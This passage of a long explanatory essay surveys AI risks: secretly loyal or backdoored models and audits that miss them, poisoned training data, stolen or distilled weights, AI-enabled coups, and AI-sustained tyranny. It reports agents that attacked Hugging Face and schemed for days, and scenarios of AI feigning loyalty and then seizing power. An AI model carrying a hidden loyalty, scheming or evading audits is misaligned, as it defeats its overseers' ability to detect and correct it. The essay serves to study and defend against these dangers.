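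This failure was partly due to the loyalty appearing inconsistently. Even when the automated auditor had both the name and the circumstances, the behaviour appeared in only 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. The smallest Qwen model also gave loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time before anyone had tampered with it. An auditor therefore needs an untampered version for comparison, which a customer may not have.

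In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got better results on a wider range of faults. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could chat with each model and then make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. These figures cover all the behaviours, and flattery is much easier to spot than a loyalty that rarely shows. The training method also made a large difference. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It hardly helped with models that had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against confessing, which is the method a competent attacker would presumably choose.

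Researchers worry most about a more sophisticated loyalty than any of these, in which a model plots for its master over months. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence to do that. Their judgement quickly became dated, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face schemed for days, though they had no master.

### Has China stolen American models?

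After the American elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, said it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing the weights of American models. He offered no evidence, but added that this might give it more access to the models than the American government has. The same month, Paul Christiano warned that very powerful systems would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen if a company built them and then delayed their release. Mowshowitz thinks it looks impossible to protect a model from a state once copies are running in the data centres of several cloud companies.

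In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a different and more detailed accusation, that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had distilled American models by training on their answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly made millions of requests from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on the country's progress, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot had distilled GPT-6 Astra rests largely on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*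 calls it unverified.

Distillation can copy much of what a model can do, but it doesn't give the copier the original's weights. CNN also cites a Google report that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code, which shows that people want the weights. None of these sources contains a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a thief would hide it and a victim might not know. Weights can leak. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with selected researchers.

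A stolen copy would mainly add to misuse. The thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, while the owner's version would keep working as before. The theft becomes a case of corruption if people rely on the altered copy. An intruder might replace the genuine model on the company's own computers with the altered one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. Customers of unauthorised resellers are exposed in a simpler way, since they have only the reseller's word for which model they are using.

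### When a loyalty would matter to the world

A disloyal chatbot might swing an election or ruin a company, but to cause global harm it would have to control something that a very large number of people depend on. The LessWrong essay names three abilities that might each be enough: doing AI research without people, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. It describes persuasion as speculative and predicts that physical control will take longer to achieve than automated research.

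The most obvious risk is in military systems. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that works normally in tests but does not fire at targets carrying a certain mark. A country that relied on a fleet of such drones could lose a battle and might lose the war. A global catastrophe would require a more dangerous failure, such as a corrupted model that interpreted attack warnings for a nuclear state or one that ran the forces of several countries at once. The second case is unlikely for now because people still operate most military equipment.

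Software is a more plausible route because so few models write so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028, when AI writes 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence corrupts one popular programming model, which then leaves subtle flaws in the software of banks, defence contractors and public services. The developer discovers this nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. One act of tampering thus weakens thousands of systems that an ordinary hacker would have to break into separately. To cause a global catastrophe, the attackers would still have to exploit the flaws in many countries and keep systems down long enough to cost lives.

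Specialists worry most that a tampered model could help build later ones. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that these attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to a successor it trained, and the successor could do the same, with no further help from the attacker. Such a model might behave well for years while companies and governments gave it more responsibility. Wiblin says new evidence suggests that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

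This is possible, but it goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow habit in fairly small models and did not test whether it would pass to a successor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to act for whoever it is loyal to. The loyalty would also have to survive months of further training by people who didn't know it was there. The LessWrong essay concludes that an attacker would need to make the model resist correction, which is a second difficult task.

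### Defences

Screening the training data looks more promising than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 conversations from each of their training sets. In the least poisoned set, where about 3 per cent of the data was poisoned, it gave three conversations the worst rating, and one of them was poisoned. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a collection the size of the web, so a developer would have to screen everything and then deal with the false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a poisoning technique that a screening model failed to catch even when given an exact description of how the attack worked.

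Auditors can narrow the search by asking whom a model might serve. The LessWrong essay counts about 25 people who deserve priority, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if technical staff with access to training are included. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each name in each suspicious situation, with perhaps 20 conversations per combination. That makes 50,000 conversations for 25 names and 100 situations (an illustrative number), which a large developer could run, and 40 million for 2,000 names and 1,000 situations.

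Companies can address the problem earlier by controlling access to training. They can log every change, require a second person to approve it, and use digital signatures to confirm that the model they run is the one they trained. After the May incident, xAI promised a simple version of this for Grok's prompts. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends applying the same rules to executives, but that is hard to enforce when the security staff report to them. The LessWrong essay suggests monitoring employees' requests to AI systems, since a plotter would probably need AI help to plant a sophisticated loyalty and would have to ask for it in ordinary language. The AI that does the monitoring can also be tampered with. The research agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

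A government can also buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. One plotter is unlikely to have corrupted them all, so a biased answer from one should stand out against the rest. The models aren't fully independent, though, because they learn from much the same public web, and some developers train on the output of other companies' models. That output can carry hidden traits even after filtering. The check also requires models of roughly equal ability. According to the LessWrong essay, it is more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others. Its customers would then have no comparable model to test it against.

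## Seizing power with AI

People who want to seize a country have always needed help from many others, some of whom refuse. Someone who secretly made a country's military robots loyal to them could use the robots to overthrow its government. A president or a general might not need secrecy, because the armed forces already take their orders.

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. One of their commanders later testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag the members of parliament out. Within three hours, enough members had reached the chamber to vote the decree down.

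Refusing an order does not always stop others from carrying it out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors arrested him, other officers obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Replacing most of an army is harder than replacing one general, though, and rulers rarely know in advance how many of their troops will refuse.

Dean Ball writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state depends on soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run it, and workers whose wages or output it can tax. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though he wrote this in a personal capacity. He expects that autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, software could replace many of the officials, and data centres could produce the revenue. A ruler would then have much less reason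 to bargain with anybody.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part. This is probably too strong, since welfare states support many people whose work they do not need. But those people have votes and working relatives, and it is hard to say how long either would protect them in a country that could run without human labour.

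### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that one person or a very small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. They say this was far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they published. AI has since come closest to what they assume in hacking, while robot soldiers are still a long way off.

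The size of an AI workforce matters as much as its skill. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it, each able to work nearly five times as many hours a year as an American employee. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. For comparison, about 20 million people worldwide work in research and development.

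The argument then describes three ways in which such a workforce could help somebody seize power.

A company or government could replace its staff with AI systems that openly put one person's instructions first, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the managers reply that these would reduce productivity. The company then has a workforce that would carry out a harmful request that a human engineer might have leaked to a newspaper.

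Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model, because that person could have AI systems do the work and pass the loyalty on to later models. Researchers have so far planted only much simpler loyalties, in fairly small models.

A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to build it, or a government may merge those companies into a single project for security reasons. Access may also narrow within the project. Today, companies let employees use versions without the public safeguards because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, the company no longer needs to give those employees access. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored model to improve productivity, and a president could demand one for national security.

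These advantages reinforce one another. A chief executive with openly loyal AI engineers can order them to make the next model secretly loyal, and the human colleagues who might have objected have already left. A president with a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get the legislature to approve obedient robots.

Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power with AI. They think the most likely plotter starts out wanting much less than total power. That seems right, and it makes the danger harder to spot, because a leader who wants obedient staff for ordinary reasons takes the same early steps as one planning a coup.

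### An army turned on its own government

The pieces of their argument fit together into one path that a head of state could follow.

1. Tension with a rival country rises. The armed forces hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers.
2. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
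3. The head of state asks a private AI adviser which of the robots would follow an illegal order. Human plotters have to sound out their colleagues, any of whom might report them.
4. The robots receive an order to surround the parliament and arrest the opposition, perhaps with false reports that its members are planning treason.
5. Other units hesitate or cannot get through. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions, because these were able to keep the rest of the army from intervening.
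6. Officials and workers go on strike, and AI systems do their jobs.

The second step looks like the easiest to prevent, at least when an order is clearly illegal. Developers could train military robots to refuse any order to act against the parliament, and Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The rule about refusing orders is harder to apply in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims that the law supports it. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon from office, but a robot outside the parliament would have had to decide whether to obey his order the night he gave it.

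False information in the fourth step would make the robots' judgement even worse. A soldier outside a parliament can look around, talk to the crowd and call home, but an AI system may know only what its commanders tell it. Davidson and colleagues expect such systems to be easier to fool than people for that reason, so even a robot that put the law first might be tricked into helping to overthrow it.

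Unlike the first five steps, the last would require automating most of the country's work, so that strikes could not remove the ruler. A country might have a robot army years before it has a robot economy. During that time, strikes by engineers, lorry drivers and tax officials could still bring a usurper down, as a general strike helped to defeat the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920.

In a second scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the United States merges its leading AI work into one project in 2030, and the official in charge gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse what he is building, so he has the AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. The army buys those systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. The official believes throughout that he is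 preventing a disaster, which is a plausible motive for someone who would never have joined an ordinary coup. The scenario depends on the loyalty lasting through several generations of models, which nobody has demonstrated.

Some ways of seizing power with AI don't require robots. An elected leader could use AI to watch opponents, write propaganda, replace civil servants and look for weaknesses in the constitution. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls this autocratisation. It would probably become possible before any military route, because it depends mostly on reading and writing, which AI already does well. It is also slow, so courts, voters and journalists would have more than one chance to stop it.

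A few people might gain control without any seizure of power that others could stop. Rose Hadshar, who helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, described such a scenario to 80,000 Hours. Americans keep voting and elect whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits. They accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Hadshar thinks such a group could come to control the political decisions that matter for the whole world.

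### The obedience paradox

For most of its history, AI alignment research has tried to make AI systems reliably do what people want, which is also what someone plotting a coup would want from them. *Extreme power concentration, a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, points out that AI that reliably does what its operators want would give them immense power, because it reduces their need for everyone else.

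The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals, and an aligned one by pursuing its user's. Many current alignment methods plausibly reduce the first danger but increase the second. A method that makes a model follow a hospital's instructions more reliably also makes it follow those of a general planning a coup, who would otherwise be less sure what the model would do on the day.

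According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. He also warned that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everybody else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict is unavoidable. Developers can align a system with something other than its user's wishes, such as the law. They can also train it to refuse a short list of acts no matter who asks, such as firing on civilians or building a hidden loyalty into another model. But the more freely a system may judge its commander's orders, the more the commander has to trust its judgement, which people who fear misaligned AI want to avoid. A short list of refusals seems the better option because it gives a good deal of protection while giving up little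 control, but whoever owns the weights can train the refusals away.

A plotter might also misjudge the AI. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who stages a successful coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' work on the subject, lists two related complaints. The first is that most takeovers may involve both human and AI ambition, so nobody could tell a human takeover from an AI takeover at the time. The second is that once power is lost, it may matter little whether humans or AI took it. Both complaints have some force after a takeover, but the distinction matters beforehand because the precautions differ. For example, testing an AI model for bad goals would not stop a general from seizing power with an obedient one.

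### Rulers and company chiefs

Rulers already have armies, police forces and the legal right to give orders, but in most countries they lack the best AI. The head of a leading AI company has the AI but none of those other powers. Large states are also far richer than any company. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

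One person can control a company more completely than any elected leader controls a state. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism* reports that Musk kept roughly 85 per cent of the votes when SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Only the class of shares he controls can vote to remove him. A board that suspected such a founder of making the company's models secretly loyal to him could object but not dismiss him.

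Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS in September 2026 that one government could abuse AI just as easily as one company could. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange, in which he preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies. He has an interest in keeping his company out of a single government's hands. If anything, he understates the danger from governments, because a government that obtained the best AI would already control an army.

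In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how a company might overcome that disadvantage. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and at the current pace of progress, such a small lead doesn't give any company much power over the others. Cotra asks what would happen to the same lead during an intelligence explosion.

Suppose that company A is four months ahead of company B when A's AI becomes able to do all of its research. Davidson, in a forecast that *AI-Enabled Coups* cites, estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would then produce as much progress in four months as three years would at the recent pace. If that happened, A would be three years ahead in ability by the time B reached the point where A started. That is about the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and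 ChatGPT. B could then speed up as well, but A would already have had time to use its advantage.

At that point, Cotra argues, the only way to defend against A's AI would be to use A's AI. If it came from Anthropic, for example, the police and the army might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude. A company could exploit this by selling the government a system that secretly put the company's orders above the chain of command. Or it could keep its superhuman workforce to itself and design weapons that threatened the American armed forces.

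Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but sees two difficulties. A close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and nobody knows how to arrange a tie. She prefers two rules:

- A company must sell to anyone any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and must have internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

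An outside body would have to check compliance with both rules. The first would stop a company from using a far stronger model than its customers and its government have, but it would also give criminals and hostile states access to that model unless the safeguards held. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) raises the same difficulty with any plan to spread advanced AI widely, because more holders means more danger from competition between them. The first rule also would not equalise computing power, since a customer might rent a thousand copies of a model while its developer ran a million. The second rule is more attractive because it gives nobody access to a more dangerous model, but it relies on inspectors being able to find a hidden loyalty.

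Cotra's argument also depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the research needs more chips or slow experiments, a four-month lead might amount to only eight months of ordinary progress, which would be valuable but not enough to overpower an army. The lead would also shrink if somebody stole the model.

One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, and that the executive branch would then decide what the models are trained to value. That would end the danger of a company overpowering the state, but it would give the head of the executive branch close to the kind of control over AI that Davidson and colleagues fear most.

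### The East India Company

A company has ruled a large part of the world before. The East India Company received an English royal charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 and governed much of India. *Techno-oligarchy*, an opinion column in Daily Sabah, compares the East India Company with SpaceX. SpaceX's satellites carry communications on battlefields, so its decisions can affect what a state's army can do.

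The analogy is strongest in how commercial power became political power. The company hired soldiers to protect its trade, used them to win territory, and paid for more soldiers with taxes from that territory. An AI company could follow a similar course if governments came to depend on its models for defence. Its influence would grow with each contract, even if it had never planned to rule anyone.

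The comparison fails in some respects. The company had to pay and persuade its soldiers, most of whom were Indians. Many of them rebelled in 1857, and the following year the British state took over the company's territory and army. A company with robot soldiers would not face that kind of rebellion. Parliament also had 85 years to tighten its control over the company after passing its first major law to do so in 1773, while Cotra's scenario might allow only months. And the company never had better weapons than the British state, so it could not resist when the state decided to replace it, though the Indian rulers it had defeated had been much less able to stand up to the company.

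The precedent is therefore mixed evidence for the claim that governments can control their own companies. Britain eventually brought the company under control, but only long after the famine of 1770 in Bengal, when at least a million people died while the company kept collecting taxes. For more than a century, the British state had also been the company's partner in much of what it did. A government may have little desire to restrain a company that brings profits home by harming people abroad.

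### The Forethought estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most specific numbers, including a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The post appeared under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong and was written for the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Heads of government account for most of that figure. The likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that a democracy's leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Nonplus puts the figure that low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

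The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. For a reader who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, it implies a risk of about 11 or 12 per cent, before adding any risk from futures in which either fails. The second assumption reflects the obedience paradox, because it limits the estimate to futures in which the alignment problem has been solved.

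The author calls the inputs gut estimates. Some went directly into the result, while others, on finer points, went into a simple model. Such a model can keep a person's guesses consistent with one another but cannot make them accurate, and the post gives wide ranges. The figure also does not independently confirm Davidson and colleagues' argument, since it comes from the same organisation and much the same line of thought.

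The ranking of the routes is better supported than the total of 23 per cent, because it rests on facts that do not depend on superintelligence. Heads of government already command armies, and companies operate under laws that governments enforce. Someone who thinks 23 per cent is absurdly high could still agree that an alliance between a president and an AI company is more dangerous than a company acting alone.

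### Obstacles to a seizure of power

Rivals are the most familiar obstacle to seizing power with AI. Dickens observes that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. A plotter with excellent AI would face opponents who had excellent AI too. The economist Jason Furman has described the leading edge of the industry as fiercely competitive. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, published after Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model in 2026, quotes him but gives reasons for doubt. Two companies seemed to dominate the sale of models, and both stood to gain from attackers and defenders who could not risk using anything weaker. Competition protects the public only if the rivals are still nearly equal when someone tries to seize power, and Cotra's argument is about a time when they might not be.

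Foreign rivals can do less to prevent a coup than to prevent a conquest. China's nuclear weapons could deter an American dictator from attacking China, but they probably couldn't remove him from office. Countries rarely use force to reverse a coup elsewhere, and they would be least likely to try it against a nuclear-armed state.

The strongest reason not to expect a robot coup in the next few years is that robots and weapons take time to build and armies are slow to replace their equipment, as Steckler argued about takeovers by AI itself. Davidson and colleagues reply that a plotter could hack into autonomous weapons the army already had, and that controlling a fraction of them might be enough. This depends on the army having already automated a good deal. They also reply that autocratisation would not require weapons at all. This is convincing, but autocratisation is a slower and more familiar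 danger, which several democracies have faced without advanced AI.

People might also notice a coup in time to stop it, since a government cannot replace its soldiers with thousands of robots in secret. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that there are centuries of thought about checks and balances to draw on. She would like AI tools that help people understand events, and access to the best AI for every branch of government, so that a parliament or a court could keep up with a president. But many of the steps towards a coup would look innocent, because better defences, cheaper administration and tighter security around dangerous models are all reasonable aims. Steps taken inside a company may be even harder to notice. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though nobody at the company was trying to conceal it.

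A government can cut off electricity to any firm on its soil, freeze its bank accounts and arrest its directors. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, publicly accused Vladimir Putin of presiding over corruption. The authorities arrested him later that year, and he spent more than ten years in detention. IBTimes UK's *Russian Oligarchs Fear Putin but Quietly Weigh Russia's Future* reports that Russia's tycoons, who together hold about 695 billion dollars, have still not organised any opposition.

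Khodorkovsky's money could not protect him from the police. A superhuman hacking system might protect a company better, but it runs in large data centres that any army could surround. Unless the company already had weapons, it would need to act before the government grew alarmed, or keep officials from understanding what the system could do. This is good reason to doubt that a company could seize power alone, but not that a government could. Putin's power over Russian business is part of what makes him so hard to remove, and a president who could arrest the head of an AI company could also tell that person whose instructions the models should follow.

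### From one country to the world

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. None was a global catastrophe. An AI-enabled coup in a small country might be much harder to reverse, but its direct victims would still be the people of that country.

Whether a coup is a global catastrophe depends more on what the new rulers could do to other countries than on how many people they rule. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a brutal dictatorship there would directly affect fewer people than the tenth of humanity that Grey and Segerie use as their threshold. China is above that threshold, with about 17 per cent, but a change of dictator in Beijing might make little difference to anyone abroad.

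Davidson and colleagues think that the country with the best AI might come to dominate all the others, so that whoever seized that country would in effect control the world. The country could stop other states from building advanced AI, or invent weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons once did. It could also come to dominate through faster economic growth. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose that one country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 20 per cent a year while the rest grow by 3 per cent. It would produce nine-tenths of the total after about 22 years, or after about nine if it grew by 50 per cent a year. Other countries would have two decades to copy the technology or form an alliance in the first case and much less time in the second, but growth of 50 per cent a year would need something like an intelligence explosion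 and a similarly rapid expansion of factories.

Nuclear weapons would make any quicker conquest difficult. A dictator in Washington would have to disarm Russia and China almost completely, which looks very hard even with much better AI, or persuade them that resistance was hopeless. AI-enabled world domination therefore requires far stronger assumptions than an AI-enabled coup, and a person can take the danger of such coups seriously while doubting that one would ever lead to world domination.

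A seizure of power could do the world great harm even if the new regime never conquered it. Russia or China might attack the United States if it believed that a new American regime was about to gain permanent superiority. The regime would also have fewer officials who could obstruct a terrible order, as Albert Speer obstructed Hitler's 1945 order to destroy Germany's infrastructure.

Trade in AI could also allow one group to seize power in several countries. Countries that cannot build advanced AI will buy it, many from the same two or three suppliers. If one supplier's military systems were secretly built to obey someone other than the buyer, that person could disarm or overthrow a dozen governments in the same week. This is far-fetched today, but it would be much more plausible if armies bought robots as readily as they have bought fighter aircraft, often from a single foreign manufacturer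 whose software they cannot inspect.

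## Whether AI could make a tyranny permanent

When a dictatorship falls, the survivors can rebuild. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. Vietnam's army drove them from power in 1979, and Cambodia's population is now more than double what it was before their rule. A regime that nobody could ever remove would prevent such a recovery. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or forever.

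No tyranny has come close to being permanent. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69. Some argue that a future regime could last far longer because AI might prevent everything that ended earlier ones.

### How such regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. He quotes a list from George Orwell's novel *1984* of the ways rulers fall: foreigners conquer them, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or they lose the will to govern. Caplan's own history of the Soviet Union and China gives most weight to the death of the leader. Many people would add economic failure to these causes, but Caplan would not.

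Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. To prevent such a defeat, AI would have to make a regime too strong for any rival to attack. Nuclear weapons already give a regime most of that protection, so AI would add less against foreign defeat than against the other ways a tyranny can end.

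Revolts have rarely succeeded against a government willing to shoot. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan therefore doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. Some revolts succeed when the army changes sides, as Romania's did in December 1989. To prevent such revolts, a government would need AI that could find the organisers before a crowd gathered, and troops that could not change sides. Software can already do some of the work of finding organisers, but such troops would have to be a robot army, which coup plotters would also want.

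Splits among the elite are harder to prevent because the senior officials who might cause them hide their doubts. In 2008 Caplan imagined a regime screening out such officials with brain scans or genetic tests. Using a language model to read every official's messages is much closer to existing technology, but it could miss the doubts of officials who have learned, over decades of rising through a party, what not to write down.

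Succession has done the most to end totalitarian rule. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev, and six years later the country had broken up. Caplan suggests that drugs to extend life could have kept Stalin and Mao in office until today. AI might keep a ruler's regime going after his death by carrying out his instructions.

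Economic failure brought these governments down only indirectly. Caplan points out that Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Poverty mattered because senior officials travelled, saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and stopped believing in their own system.

A regime could keep its officials from seeing this by cutting itself off, as Albania did and North Korea largely still does. But it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind them, until they could remove it at little risk. AI could ease this dilemma, because a closed country whose AI did good research would need foreign ideas less and could stay isolated without becoming weak. This may be AI's most important contribution to a lasting tyranny, though it gets less attention than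 surveillance cameras.

Caplan's worst case was a world with no free countries left for comparison. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries never fell, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admits that the figures involve guesswork. On Econlib (2008), he added that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

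### Goals that outlive their founder

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed the idea of rule without succession in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), published by Forethought. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to run institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or more.

1. The founders store their goals in digital form. This might be a text, or an AI system that judges cases as they would have judged them.
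2. AI systems take over the work of government, including its defence. They do not age, so the founders never have to hand power to a younger generation with other ideas.
3. Many copies of the systems check one another. If one starts to behave differently, the others restore it from the stored original.
4. The founders keep copies in many places, so that no earthquake, fire or local attack destroys them all.

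The third step can make failure much rarer. Suppose that each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a given year (an invented figure). A government run by a single copy would fail about once in 1,000 years. If three copies decided by majority and any faulty copy was repaired each year, the government would fail only if at least two went wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million each year, or about once in 330,000 years.

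That result depends on the copies failing independently. Random damage to stored data meets that condition, but a flaw in the original model would be present in every copy, so a majority vote would not correct it. The copies would also have to apply old goals to situations the founders never imagined, and they could all agree on an interpretation the founders would have rejected.

The argument depends on three large assumptions. AI must be able to do every job the regime depends on. Its makers must know how to give it goals that it will keep, which nobody can yet do reliably. And the regime must be strong enough that no outside power can overthrow it, either because it has no rivals or because all the major powers agreed to set it up. If all three hold, the case that such a regime could last a very long time is fairly good. The report argues that lock-in is feasible, which is a much weaker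 claim than that it is likely.

Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this may be the most important century in history, but later called it a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He described his treatment of it as hand-wavy and noted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report fills much of that gap, though no experiment can test a claim about millions of years.

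### What AI already does for China's government

The best statistical evidence about AI and political control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

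Police bought more facial-recognition AI, and sharper cameras to use with it, in the three months after unrest. Forces that bought more of the AI went on to recruit fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits had skilled desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the software worked, because the places that bought the most were also the most prone to protest. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used kinds of weather that make unrest more likely and that no government controls. The same weather led to less unrest in districts whose police had acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect, which suggests that the policing mattered, not just the district's wealth or modernity.

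The software firms gained too. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a firm was producing about 49 per cent more software products than otherwise expected, including products for ordinary customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Government spending on repression thus helped to fund better AI, some of which other governments could buy.

This is good evidence that facial recognition can reduce protest, but the records of unrest come from a database built on news reports. If stronger policing also kept protests out of the news, some of the measured effect would be a fall in reporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Police later traced some of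 the protesters through their phones. If Caplan is right, protest is not the main threat to totalitarian rulers.

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a program that combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered one of the platform's phone apps in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or any of 51 internet tools. According to a leaked police bulletin from June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week, and police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706.

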